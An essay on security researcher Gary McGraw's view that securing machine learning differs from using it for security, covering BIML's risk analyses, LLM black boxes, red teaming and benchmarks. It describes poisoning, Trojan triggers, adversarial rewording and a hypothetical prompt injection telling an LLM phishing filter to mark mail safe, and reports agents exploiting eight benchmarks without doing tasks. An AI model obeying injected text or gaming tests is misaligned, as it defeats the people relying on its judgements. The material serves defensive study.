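# Gary McGraw on securing machine learning versus using machine learning for security

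## The two problems and how McGraw separates them

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from data instead of step-by-step instructions. Security teams use ML systems as tools, for instance to detect malware or find flaws in other programs. Practitioners call this "ML for security" or "AI for security". An ML system is also software that an attacker can tamper with and its builders can design badly. Protecting it is called the "security of ML" or "security of AI". Gary McGraw, one of the founders of software security as a field, has argued since 2020 that these are different problems. His research is about the security of ML.

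McGraw worked on neural networks before he worked on security. He earned a dual doctorate in cognitive science and computer science at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter, where he wrote a thesis program that took a few letters of an alphabet and designed the rest in the same style. His first publication, in 1989, was on a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own outputs back in as inputs (McGraw and Farrow, *Interview with Gary McGraw*, 2024). By his own account, he knew nothing about security when he joined the company later named Cigital in 1995. He started there on a US defence research grant to automatically find a common kind of memory error in code. He stayed for 23 years and wrote several books, including *Building Secure Software* (2001, with John Viega). Synopsys bought Cigital in 2016, and McGraw resigned in January 2019. That month, he and three associates founded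 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a non-profit research group in Virginia.

Here, an ML system means the data, the training, the resulting model, and the model's inputs and outputs. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, the slides of a conference talk, McGraw (2022) used triangles to explain how such a system differs from an ordinary program. An ordinary program specifies how to find a triangle by looking for three line segments that intersect. The builder of an ML system supplies many examples of triangles and, in McGraw's words, must "hope the model solves the problem in a reasonable fashion". Because no programmer wrote a line of code that makes the decision, there is no such line to correct.

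An email filter can learn to spot phishing (mail that poses as a bank or a colleague to get a password) from a large store of messages that people have marked as fraudulent or honest. To test this use of ML for security, a company thinking of buying the filter can run it on fresh messages and count how many frauds get through and how many honest messages it blocks.

Whether someone can fool or corrupt the filter is a separate matter. A fraudster might reword a message, perhaps only slightly, until the filter passes it. Security researchers call such a message an adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that the model misjudges it. Or the fraudster might open a few thousand accounts and mark phishing mail as honest, so that the filter learns to pass it in the next round of training, an attack called data poisoning. A filter that catches nearly everything could also leak the private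 mail in its training data.

A good score on the buyer's test reveals little about any of this, for a technical reason. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019), the article that introduced BIML's research, explains that developers usually test an ML system on examples from the same pool as its training data. The test shows how the filter handles mail that resembles the mail it learned from, but it doesn't guarantee how the filter will handle a different kind of mail, which is what an attacker looks for. The article includes spam misidentification among the attacks that had already succeeded.

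### The statement of January 2020

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), a BIML report published as version 1.0 on 13 January 2020, identifies 78 risks in a generic ML system. Before listing the risks, McGraw and his colleagues write that "our work focuses on 'security of ML' as opposed to 'ML for security'" (p. 5). They define security of ML as helping engineers make sure that their ML system is secure, and ML for security as using ML technology to implement security features.

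They call this "an important distinction" and complain that in some cases earlier authors blurred the two practices by "confusingly" taking up both in the same work. Their one example is a paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues. They close by promising to keep to the security of ML as best they can.

That is the whole passage, five sentences long. It sets the scope of a report. It contains no claim that ML for security is worthless, or that it draws effort away from the security of ML, and the pair of terms already stands in quotation marks, with no suggestion that BIML coined it. (By May 2026 McGraw was going further, and remarked on his Silver Bullet Security Podcast that industry seemed "over focused" on AI for security.)

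Five months later, McGraw (2020) made the point again, even more briefly, in *Expert Insights*, a 12 June article for the trade site Dark Reading. He wrote that security has an important role to play in ML, adding in brackets that he meant "not using ML for security, mind you, but rather securing ML technology itself". Neither text argues for the distinction at any length, so readers have to infer his reasons from the surrounding text. Most of those reasons are historical.

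### Penetrate and patch

One page before drawing the distinction, McGraw and his co-authors recall the software world of about 1995. Hackers were exposing and exploiting bugs in everyday programs while companies were moving the same programs onto the internet. The press covered each exploit excitedly, someone fixed the bug, and the next exploit arrived. Hardly anyone worked on the engineering that kept producing the bugs, because fixing them one at a time "seemed like good progress". The security world came to call this routine "penetrate and patch". Around the turn of the millennium, after several years of this, the field concluded that bad software was the root problem and that someone needed to work out how to build good software.

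McGraw's first two books were about the security of the programming language Java. He thought the engineers who created it were phenomenally good, and he wondered how they had got security so wrong and where less gifted engineers could learn to do better. "The answer was nowhere," he told Farrow, so he and Viega wrote their book.

In 2020 McGraw and colleagues thought an old pattern was repeating. Researchers had shown some spectacular, mostly theoretical attacks on ML systems, and the press had covered them in the usual way. "Exploit a bug, hype things up in the popular press, lather, rinse, repeat," they write. They thought very few people had paid attention to the security of the ML systems themselves.

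This partly explains why the blurring bothered him, although he does not spell out the link. If "AI and security" is one subject, a better malware detector counts as progress in it, even when nobody has examined how the detector's design could fail. Defeating the latest attack also counts as progress if ML security is treated as a list of attacks, even when the design of the attacked system goes unexamined.

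McGraw's emphasis on design comes from his experience with ordinary software, where he distinguishes bugs, which are mistakes in the code, from flaws, which are mistakes in the design. He says flaws make up half of the security defects in most software. Penetration testing, which means attacking a running system to find its weaknesses, "often happens after the fact", when repairs are difficult and costly. When the target is an AI system, this is usually called red teaming. McGraw ranks penetration testing below what he calls architectural risk analysis (ARA), which means going through a system's design component by component to find and rank the risks. ARA is his form of threat modelling, which produces a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it, and where. The case for starting from the design looks even stronger for ML systems, because so much of what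 they do is not in their code.

The other half of his case is about the people who build ML. In The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security*, an interview from June 2019, he said that many people were using ML for all sorts of things and "they're not really thinking about security while they're building these systems". It reminded him of software in the early 1990s. His example was a bank that trains a system on customers' financial records to decide who should get a loan. The system then holds traces of those records, and a hacker who can work backwards from its answers may recover what the bank meant to keep confidential. (The article also contains a line about ML security as one of the defining cybersecurity struggles of the next decade. That is the reporter's paraphrase, though it has since appeared in quotation marks as McGraw's own words.)

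McGraw's claim that builders were not thinking about security is one experienced man's impression from reading papers and talking to people, and he offers no survey. He also acknowledges work that counts against a sweeping version of the claim. In the same interview he mentions "a whole literature on attacking machine learning", and the 2020 report credits earlier work by Nicolas Papernot, who had applied classic security principles from the 1970s to ML. McGraw's narrower complaint is that the attack papers do not address how to fix the systems, "or if they're even fixable", and that Papernot's approach is mostly about looking after a system that already exists. The charge of neglect is therefore strongest when applied to design, and to builders rather than researchers who specialise in attacks.

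McGraw put it more bluntly in 2024, when he told Farrow that the deep-learning researchers whose papers he read after retiring were "completely clueless" and "they're still clueless". Farrow answered that people generally are clueless about security, which is a fair objection because it would make ML an ordinary case rather than a special one. McGraw also has business interests in the matter. The *Business* page of his website lists an advisory seat at Starseer, which builds tools for observing the inside of neural networks, and an investment in Protopia AI, which sells data protection for AI. He has also invested in Red Sift, which screens email for phishing, so he is hardly opposed to security products as such.

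McGraw still makes the comparison with the 1990s, but the year he picks varies. It was the early 1990s in 2019 and roughly 1995 in the 2020 report. In *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, Goldman (2026) reports that in April 2026 he likened the moment to the software boom of the mid-1990s, this time to calm people down, saying "We didn't have to panic when software swamped the world." A month later the year was 1998, when, according to Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the software industry was preoccupied with buffer overflows (the memory errors of McGraw's first grant) and penetration testing, much as most security people in 2026 talk about red teaming and prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that a language model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The dates are too loose to measure the field's progress, but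 the diagnosis has hardly changed in seven years.

It is less clear how much of software security carries over to machine learning. In 2019 McGraw said that two decades of lessons from software security "apply to machine learning". But McGraw (2026), introducing the relaunched show in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154*, speaks of "architectural flaws and security challenges that traditional software security can't touch". The two remarks are compatible if the method of examining the design early carries over but the old catalogue of flaws does not. That seems to be his position, but he has to show that the method works on a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

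### The dispute over words

That episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, dated 2 March 2026, also has McGraw's fullest discussion of what to call the field. His guest was Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security start-up and chairs [un]prompted, a conference whose talks McGraw helped to pick. McGraw objected that the industry uses "AI security", "adversarial AI" and "machine learning security" interchangeably. "I like machine learning security because it focuses on engineering and building stuff," he said. He then asked whether words that make machines sound human do the field a disservice. "Hallucination" annoys him most, and he would rather say that the model is wrong.

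Evron said that he could easily agree, but he mostly disagreed. He argued that terms take time to settle. In the early 2000s, writers on the same security topic used completely different vocabularies, and a reader could learn from the differences, including from what each writer left out. The vocabularies eventually converged, and he expects the same here. He also argued that using the term "ML security" will convince experienced practitioners that you understand the subject but miss "most of the people who actually need the help", because AI is the buzzword. McGraw replied, "Yep, it is," and moved on to another topic.

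His case against "adversarial" is the better developed one, and it predates this conversation. On a page of his 2022 slides headed "nomenclature matters", he objects that "adversarial machine learning" implies an attacker with intentions, while some risks need no attacker. Official use of the phrase does have that slant. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it on its *Artificial Intelligence* project page as extracting information about how an ML system behaves, or learning to manipulate its inputs to get a preferred outcome, both of which require someone to act against the system. BIML's 2020 report describes an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. It was unreliable from the start, without any attack, and McGraw holds that an unreliable system cannot be secure. On the *Science* page of his website, he therefore defines machine learning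 security without mentioning an adversary, as "building security in as applied to machine learning technology itself".

Evron has the stronger argument on whether to say "AI" or "machine learning". Outsiders can misread McGraw's preferred term, "machine learning security", as easily as the others, because it could mean either protecting ML or using ML for protection. The word "of" in "security of ML" makes it clear that the ML is being protected, and "security of AI" is just as clear. McGraw now uses "AI" when he wants a wide audience, as in the title of BIML's May 2026 paper.

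McGraw has also written that people "improperly" call ARA threat modelling, although BIML's own 2019 article offers "threat model" as another name for it. Adam Shostack reviewed the 2020 report that February in *Threat Model Thursday* on his Shostack + Friends Blog. He had discussed the term with McGraw before, saw little value in arguing about it, and followed the report's language.

The distinction has spread more widely than the preferred name. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, told McGraw in May 2026 that he had seen security chiefs present their boards with two lists of work several times, one headed "AI for security" and the other "security for AI". He said the boards then ask about safety, bias, compliance and privacy.

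## Threat modelling the machine learning system itself

An architectural risk analysis begins with a drawing of the system. For their 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues drew a generic ML system as nine components joined by arrows that show how information flows. Five components are things or collections of things, such as a dataset, and four are processes, such as training. They then listed what could go wrong at each component, ranked the risks, and picked the ten most serious for the system as a whole. They also attached controls, which are measures that might reduce a risk.

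No real system is generic, and BIML says that every design deserves its own analysis. It offers its own analysis as a starting point. An engineer matches the nine components to the parts of an actual system and decides which of the listed risks apply. BIML matched the components to the system behind Google Translate but did not do the rest of the analysis.

The slides of a talk that McGraw gave in 2021 break down the total. There are 68 risks in the components and 10 that arise only in the system as a whole, making 78. (Two entries in the 2020 report share a number, so a reader who counts them all gets 79.)

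### A phishing filter in nine parts

The phishing filter from the previous section illustrates the risks below. All of them come from BIML's 2020 report, though BIML did not analyse a phishing filter. The number after each component is McGraw's count of its risks.

1. Raw data in the world (13): metadata. The raw data are emails and the marks people put on them. Suppose every fraudulent example came from one archive, which adds its own line to the header of each message. The filter could score well by detecting that line and learn nothing about fraud.
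2. Dataset assembly (8): encoding integrity. Engineers convert the messages into a form that the learning algorithm can process. If they strip out accents on the way, a fake web address that differs from a bank's by one accent becomes identical to the real one.
3. Datasets (7): poisoning. Engineers divide the messages into sets for training, tuning and testing. The fraudster who opens a few thousand accounts and marks phishing mail as honest corrupts these sets. BIML advises engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control.
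4. Learning algorithm (11): online learning. Some filters keep learning while they are in use. A fraudster can send such a filter harmless mail at first and make it slightly more fraudulent each week, which gradually moves the line between what the filter blocks and what it passes.
5. Evaluation (7): bad evaluation data. Phishing campaigns send out thousands of nearly identical messages. If copies of one message land in both the training set and the test set, the filter earns a high score for recognising mail it has already processed.
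6. Inputs (5): adversarial examples. The fraudster rewords a message until the filter passes it.
7. Model (5): Trojan. To save money, the company starts from a free model that a stranger trained. The stranger may have trained it to pass any message containing a certain phrase.
8. Inference algorithm (5): confidence scores. Inference means running the trained model on new mail. If the filter reports that a message is 62% likely to be fraud, a fraudster can send drafts to an account of their own and keep every edit that lowers the number.
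9. Outputs (7): direct attack. An intruder sitting between the filter and the mail server changes "fraud" to "honest". Nobody knows exactly why the filter reaches its verdicts, so a false one is hard to spot.

One of the system-wide risks is "cry wolf", in which the filter raises so many alarms that staff stop reading them. McGraw and his co-authors think this is a particular problem when an ML system is used for security.

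The controls are the thinnest part of the analysis. Some are practical, such as keeping datasets under version control, checking them automatically for outliers, and periodically resetting an online system to a known state. The analysis also describes a dilemma with confidence scores, since hiding them from fraudsters also hides them from honest users, who need them to judge how far to trust a verdict. It lists no control specifically for adversarial examples, the risk it ranks first, and none at all for outputs.

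### Attacks, flaws and data

BIML divides the top ten risks into those that come from an attacker's deliberate actions and "intrinsic design flaws", which "emerge when engineers with good intentions screw things up". In the phishing filter, the telltale header line and the duplicated test messages are design flaws, because the filter would fail on ordinary mail even if nobody attacked it. BIML adds that attackers can exploit design flaws too. For example, a fraudster who found out about the header line would know that mail without it gets through.

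They also distinguish attacks from risks, defining an attack as a coordinated exploit of several risks, as when a fraudster uses the confidence scores to work out an adversarial example. They sort the known attacks into six types, according to whether the attacker manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts information from it, and whether the attacker does so through the training data, the inputs or the model. These types don't cover failures like the husky classifier's, which happened without an attacker.

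McGraw and his colleagues "go out on a limb" and call data the most important thing to consider in securing an ML system. They say the learning algorithm presents "far less of a security risk". Anyone who controls enough of the data controls what the system learns to do. Training data often come from public places with little protection, so an attacker can do all the tampering before training starts. Confidential data, like the bank's loan records, also end up inside the trained model.

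The ranking is the analysts' judgement. It isn't based on records of actual incidents or on the number of listed risks, since the learning algorithm has more of those than any component except raw data. The phishing filter suggests that the judgement is sensible, because a fraudster can add to the training data simply by sending mail but has no comparable way to reach the algorithm.

### The black box

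On 24 January 2024, BIML published a second analysis, this time of large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. BIML describes it as an adaptation of the original 78 risks to one kind of ML system, and the total rose only to 81. The bigger change was in who could carry out the analysis. In Decipher's *Q&A*, an interview about the new report, McGraw said that four of the nine components "just got put in a black box". The vendor decides what data to train on, how to divide them, and when training is finished, and customers take on those decisions with the model. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), BIML tied 23 of the 81 risks directly to the black box.

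BIML itself was an outsider and had to search for the size and cost of OpenAI's GPT-4, because OpenAI had stopped publishing such figures. When Farrow asked where the report's numbers came from, McGraw answered "Fishing around a lot". Outsiders also can't easily experiment, because comparing the effects of two training sets means training two models, which McGraw said would cost over a hundred million dollars.

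McGraw told TechTarget in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that open models don't remove the problem. A company that downloads an open model can examine its weights, the numbers set during training, but may still not know what text the model was trained on.

BIML therefore wants governments to regulate the companies that build these models, a position McGraw admits is "a little bit odd" for him. He has in mind something like the label on a can of food, which would list what went into the model and how its maker fine-tuned it. "Hey, you included 4chan, that's a terrible ingredient," he told Farrow. The 2024 report includes a suggestion for regulators with each of the 23 black-box risks. In a passage of the report that Dark Reading quotes, BIML also calls it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how companies design them.

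McGraw says a label would give buyers some idea of what the machine had become, but would not explain how it works. He also says the datasets are too big to check, so a vendor could list its sources honestly without knowing what was in them. The case for disclosure is clearest for recursive pollution, which BIML ranked as the top risk in 2024. People publish a model's mistakes online, and vendors then collect them as training data for the next model. In 2020 this was a minor entry about feedback loops, illustrated by a rumour that Google Translate had trained on its own translations. McGraw considers any text collected from the internet after 2021 "pretty suspect". A vendor could state when it collected its data without checking the documents, and a buyer could use those dates to estimate the risk.

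By 2026 McGraw was also asking about access to a model's internals. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast he asked Tim Schulz, the chief executive of Starseer, whether the security benefit was large enough to force vendors to provide that access. Schulz said it was and cited Anthropic's research on linear probes, which are simple detectors that engineers train on a model's internal activity. He said the probes worked much better against abuse than guardrails outside the model. Neither man is neutral, given Starseer's business and McGraw's advisory role there.

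### Instructions and data in one channel

In the same conversation, McGraw said that LLMs receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, a problem that no label would fix. Security engineers try to keep a program's instructions separate from its data so that nobody can disguise a command as data. "Control and data aren't supposed to be on the same channel," he said, "and here we just like stick them all in one."

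Suppose the company replaces its phishing filter with an LLM and tells it to judge each incoming message. A fraudster adds a sentence to an email saying that the security team has already approved it and the model should mark it as safe. The old filter would have treated that sentence as more evidence about the message, but the LLM might obey it. McGraw asked whether there would therefore always be a prompt injection that works.

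Schulz agreed about the mixing but was more hopeful about the consequences. He thinks the current tricks have a limited "shelf life" and that attacks will have to become far more sophisticated, although he also expects new kinds. He mentioned Google research on building parts of a prompt into a model's weights, which might help separate the operator's instructions from what a user types. He thinks the difficulty will be making a defence practical, since nobody would use even a perfect one if it added 60 seconds to every request.

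*Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026), which comes from outside McGraw's circle, supports his diagnosis by also tracing a core security problem to the use of natural language as a single medium. BIML had published the general warning in 2020, before LLMs were widely used. Its list of system-wide risks includes the confusion of data with commands, and comments that when the two mix, "bad things happen in security". This is good evidence that an old design principle can reveal a weakness in a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down. It is weaker evidence that the list is a practical guide, because the entry is about the interfaces between programs and does not indicate that ordinary prose would become the dangerous input.

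### Why not just attack it?

McGraw rejects red teaming as a substitute for analysing the design, even if it looks like a quicker way to find such weaknesses. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow. He called the government's hopes for red teaming "the dumbest thing I've ever heard in my life" in Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*.

McGraw reasons that a red team tries only the attacks it knows or can think of. If one works, the system is insecure, but if they all fail, the team has learned only that those attacks fail. He therefore calls such tests badness-ometers. A red team that sent trick messages to the phishing filter would probably find some wording that gets through, but it would find the Trojan only by guessing the secret phrase. Analysts reviewing the architecture wouldn't find the phrase either, but they would ask where the model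 came from, so the company would at least know that it was trusting a model from someone it didn't know.

McGraw goes too far when he names opponents. He told Farrow that people at NIST believe they can try the known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure. But Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's catalogue of attacks, seems unlikely to declare a system secure on that basis. He told Dark Reading that "practically all the mitigations that are out there are limited and incomplete".

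McGraw has better support from hackers. He had been angry about a White House plan to have people attack AI models at DEF CON, the largest hacker conference. In February 2025, DEF CON's own report concluded that red teaming alone cannot protect AI systems, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. This is partly because the documentation of what models should do is so fragmented, which makes it hard for testers to say when a model has broken its rules.

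*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on literature in which AI red teams did not report several standard stages of a security test, including scanning and vulnerability analysis. Traditional red teams covered the stages better, but none reported exploiting an AI component. One could read these gaps as a case for better red teaming rather than less. McGraw's logical point would still hold, because even a thorough team can't try every attack. But while a design review can show that a company needs a control, someone still has to attack the running system to find out whether the control works.

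### Familiar controls and late fixes

When McGraw asked Phil Venables on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in May 2026 how he defined ML security, Venables answered that the conversation "quickly over-fixates on micro-exploits and threats". There will be thousands of attack techniques over the years, he said, so it makes more sense to look for classes of control that deal with many at once. He proposed five:

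- Software lifecycle: protecting the integrity of the software and everything that goes into it.
- Data governance: keeping track of training data, test data and model weights, and of where they came from.
- Operational risk: putting guardrails and circuit breakers with fixed rules around a system whose behaviour varies.
- Identity and access: deciding what each application or AI agent has permission to do.
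- Testing and validation: testing continuously, because an AI system's behaviour can drift even when nobody has changed the software.

McGraw's point is that most of this is familiar from ordinary software. He also thinks that many organisations do the first badly and that very few have well-developed practices for the second.

Venables shares McGraw's dislike of chasing the latest attack, and his five classes of control are easier to act on than 78 risks because a security chief could assign each class to a team. But they don't resolve questions about a particular design, such as whether the phishing filter should display confidence scores. Access controls can limit the damage after an LLM follows a fraudster's sentence, but they don't separate that sentence from the instructions. A company that rents its model can't govern training data that the vendor won't describe, so its use of the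 second class depends on the disclosure BIML wants. Venables says that the five together will take care of all the "micro issues", citing his experience at Google but giving no figures.

The more basic objection is that designers can't see far enough ahead. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, an April article on the website of the security company Root Evidence, Jeremiah Grossman (2026) argues that people always add some security afterwards, and for good reasons. He says engineers built technologies without foreseeing buffer overflows, SQL injection or hundreds of other attack techniques because the research did not exist yet, not because they were careless. Defenders learn what matters by watching what attackers repeatedly exploit, and "every dollar spent on theoretical risk" is a dollar they can't spend on what causes real losses. For AI, he would concentrate on the places where a system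 can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems.

This is a convincing argument against a promise of complete foresight, which BIML does not make. McGraw and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that total security is never attainable and that following their principles guarantees nothing. Grossman's point about money is a stronger objection, because the 78 risks come with no estimates of likelihood or cost, and real attackers may ignore the ones at the top of the list. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the president of the AI security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading in 2024 that it would be much easier to impersonate someone and trick a company's ML engineers than to attack the model.

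One of Grossman's examples, SQL injection, supports the other side, though. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data, and the database runs it. Prompt injection is the same mistake in an LLM. Engineers may not have foreseen SQL injection, but they had known about it for decades when they built LLMs, so a design review could have caught prompt injection.

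Problems with training data are also hard to fix late. A company can add a guardrail to a model that is already running, but if it discovers after launch that its phishing filter was trained on private mail, it can't easily remove that mail from the model. Doing so generally means retraining the model from scratch without the mail, which McGraw and his colleagues call expensive and often infeasible.

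## What AI security products and benchmarks can and cannot show

McGraw complained about machine learning (ML) hype before he distinguished securing ML from using ML for security. In June 2019 he told The Parallax that among start-ups ML was "one of the hot topics and buzzwords that people use to get funded". He meant start-ups of every kind, and he added that the technology was becoming more useful because companies could now feed far more data to algorithms that were 20 years old. That August, in BIML's first article, McGraw and colleagues objected to "breathless" press coverage that had given deep learning "an almost magical status". They wrote that the use of ML was growing rapidly although it was "often poorly understood and partially motivated by hype", and they worried that organisations were adopting it haphazardly.

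McGraw was more critical of his own field in an interview with IEEE, the engineers' professional body, soon after the 2020 report. He saw "a distinct lack of science" in commercial security, where many people are sure of their methods "without real evidence". "Faith-based security is folly," he said. He was talking about security products and services in general. When the interviewer turned to ML, McGraw said only that it was new "in terms of the hype cycle" and that people were too excited about what it could do to think about the risks.

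McGraw's most direct remark on ML for security came in the Silver Bullet Security Podcast episode with Phil Venables, which BIML released on 1 May 2026. McGraw said that "the industry seems over focused on AI for security", meaning the use of AI to do security, "to the detriment of security of AI". He said this while introducing a question about how Venables defines ML security, and Venables answered the question without addressing the premise. The complaint is a single hedged sentence, and McGraw gave no figures for what companies spend on either problem.

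McGraw complains of hype and neglect, but his documented remarks include no verdict on "AI-powered" security products as such, and he doesn't call the tools useless. When Decipher asked him in February 2024 how security teams could use AI, he suggested configuration work and short processes inside "really really tight" guidelines. He then gave the favourable example of Red Sift, which looks for fake websites, such as a copy of Bank of America's site in Thailand. Its software uses ML to search network records and the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and flags sites that are probably fraudulent so that someone can review them and shut them down.

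McGraw mentioned in that interview that he was advising Red Sift. According to the business page of his website, McGraw chaired its technical advisory board from May 2022 to January 2026, and he is still an investor. In a CV from July, McGraw (2026) lists four companies that he currently advises:

- Starseer, which builds tools for looking inside AI models.
- Vaultree, which works on ways to compute with data while it stays encrypted.
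- Raven White, which fights phishing.
- Maxmyinterest, which manages cash deposits.

Starseer gains if buyers worry more about the security of AI, and Red Sift gains if they want more AI for security. McGraw's complaint that industry focuses too much on using AI for security therefore helps his interest in Starseer and, if anything, hurts his interest in Red Sift. The business page also lists Legit Security, which protects companies' software development, but the CV lists that role as ending in 2026.

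### A meter that reads only badness

McGraw had doubts about testing before he worked on ML. In March 2026 he explained to Gadi Evron on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that a "badness-ometer" is a tool that "means pretty much nothing when it reads zero". He thought he had published the idea in about 2006, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's.

By then McGraw had built such a tool himself. He lists a prize-winning 2000 paper, written with Viega and two others, on ITS4, a program that scans C and C++ code for vulnerabilities. From 2004 to 2010 he also chaired the technical advisory board of Fortify, whose code scanner, he told Farrow, grew out of his early research grants.

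The phishing filter shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 trick messages at random from a large collection and the filter stops them all. Statistically, the tester can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 0.3% of the messages in that collection. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.)

That is useful to know, so "pretty much nothing" understates its value. But the figure holds only for the collection the tester sampled. A fraudster rewrites one message until it gets through and then sends it to everybody, rather than picking messages at random.

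McGraw now applies the term to AI. He told Evron that the ML world was "flooded" with red-teaming reports and evals (standard tests of a model) that were "really just fancy" badness-ometers. He asked whether architectural risk analysis might lead to a real security meter. Evron didn't know if there would ever be one, but he was more accepting of badness-ometers. He argued that security people have trained themselves not to frighten executives, so companies don't understand how fast they need to move. A meter that shows only bad news might at least get them moving. McGraw saw "a lot of truth" in this. He recalled that in the early days of Java security, it had taken some fear to make Netscape and Microsoft pay attention.

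### No Security Meter for AI

BIML published its own answer to McGraw's question on 13 May 2026 in *No Security Meter for AI*, a paper by McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. The paper opens with a company that wants its AI to be secure and wonders whether getting the highest possible score on a security benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, would be enough. BIML says it would not, for two separate reasons.

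One reason is that benchmarks are poor measures even of ability. In the newsletter that announced the paper, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) says that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it. The questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory. BIML adds that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance, and it calls current security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater".

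Even a perfect benchmark of a model couldn't show whether a system that uses it is secure. BIML describes security as an emergent property of a system, which means that it depends on how the parts work together and can't be determined from any one of them. Suppose a company uses the same LLM in two phishing filters. One filter can only label messages, while the other can also delete mail and send replies. The model has the same benchmark score in both, but a fraudster who tricks the second filter can do far more damage.

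The paper claims that a model "that performs well on security tasks is not necessarily a secure model". For example, an LLM might explain every phishing technique correctly and still follow an instruction in a phishing email. The claim is modest, since models that do well on security tasks may still often be secure, and it seems hard to dispute.

The claim that benchmarks "don't actually work for measuring AI capabilities" is much broader. BIML supports it with UC Berkeley research on eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to BIML, the researchers showed that an agent could exploit all eight and get a near-perfect score without completing a single task. That is a good reason to distrust a high score when nobody has checked how the agent got it, but it doesn't show that most high scores are fake. These benchmarks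 are also meant to test how well agents do their tasks, not how well they resist attack.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of an April workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, identifies three basic classes of vulnerability in how researchers benchmark AI agents for security tasks. It concludes that "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure". This supports BIML's diagnosis, but the paper proposes better benchmarks, with tests that change as the threats change, tests that run the code agents write, and evaluations that cover attack and defence together.

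BIML would rather follow the route that software security took. Over 30 years, it says, the field went from attacking programs from the outside, to examining their code and design, to measuring what organisations do. The last step refers to the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create in 2009. He told Venables that it describes what the best security teams do and doesn't prescribe what anyone should do. BIML thinks a similar approach will "probably" work for AI.

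In the meantime, it recommends that companies apply good assurance processes and clean up their "WHAT piles". In his interview with Decipher, McGraw uses "what" for the examples that an ML system learns from, so cleaning the pile means cleaning the training data.

A BSIMM for AI would not be a security meter either. A company could follow every practice on the list and still release a filter that a fraudster can beat. BIML accepts that there will be no meter "no matter what we do". McGraw helped to invent the kind of instrument he is recommending.

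It may be too early to study current practice in ML security. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, McGraw asked Venables whether enough companies were doing ML security well to provide stable data. Venables thought the field was probably "on the cusp" of that. He mentioned several sets of controls that audit firms can use to check what a company is doing, including AIUC-1. McGraw was more interested in who does the work inside an ordinary company. Venables said that banks do it well because they already had teams validating models before generative AI, but that such sophistication is rare elsewhere. A study of current practice might therefore mostly describe banks and large technology companies.

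Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, reprinted the paper's summary on his blog a week after it came out, in a post titled *On AI Security*, and added only "Good report". One of his readers raised another problem for benchmarks, quoting the internet company Cloudflare as saying that a model can respond differently to the same request on different runs. A tester who sees a model refuse an attack once therefore can't be sure that it will refuse the same attack again. McGraw had made the same point about LLMs' varying responses to Decipher in 2024.

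### Testing AI that looks for software flaws

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says security teams are starting to use AI for tasks such as code review, penetration testing and deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first.

The number of flaws that such a tool finds is a badness-ometer reading. It can show that the software was in worse shape than anyone knew, but not how many flaws remain. Fixing those flaws can also turn into penetrate and patch, where a company repairs every flaw on the list without changing whatever keeps producing them. Still, each repair closes a hole that an attacker could have used.

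A tool that reports many flaws can also report many that don't exist. AWS built its Deception Benchmark to test whether models can distinguish real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe. The benchmark has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 categories of weakness. AWS tried it on 12 models from five providers.

A tool's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, can be low even if it rarely flags sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed. A tool that catches 90 of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones will produce 288 reports. Of these, 198 are false alarms, so the tool's precision is 31%. AWS warns that false alarms take up engineers' time and make teams distrust the findings that matter, a risk BIML called "cry wolf" in 2020.

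This is a sensible test for a company choosing a code-checking tool, and it measures something that a count of discovered flaws leaves out. But it has the weakness BIML describes, because AWS is releasing the dataset and future models may train on it. It also tests only the use of AI for security, so a model could rank first and still be easily misled by a comment an attacker planted in the code.

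### Evron's case for using the tools

In March, two months before McGraw's "over focused" remark, Evron argued on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that defenders can't hold back from using AI, because attackers already use it to find and exploit vulnerabilities "on the fly". He thinks security teams can no longer leave some repairs until the next day, since an attacker can exploit a flaw the minute someone discovers it. Many public notices about flaws in open-source software also name the function that contains the flaw. Defenders rely on this detail, and he doesn't think notices will keep including it.

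Evron advised security teams to start using coding agents and similar tools now. He compared a defender who doesn't to an accountant who doesn't use Excel, and called using the tools "the only way to be relevant". His start-up sells protection for AI agents, so he had a commercial reason to talk about the security of AI instead. He acknowledged this, saying he would like to tell security chiefs to come to him about protecting their agents, but that learning to use the tools mattered more.

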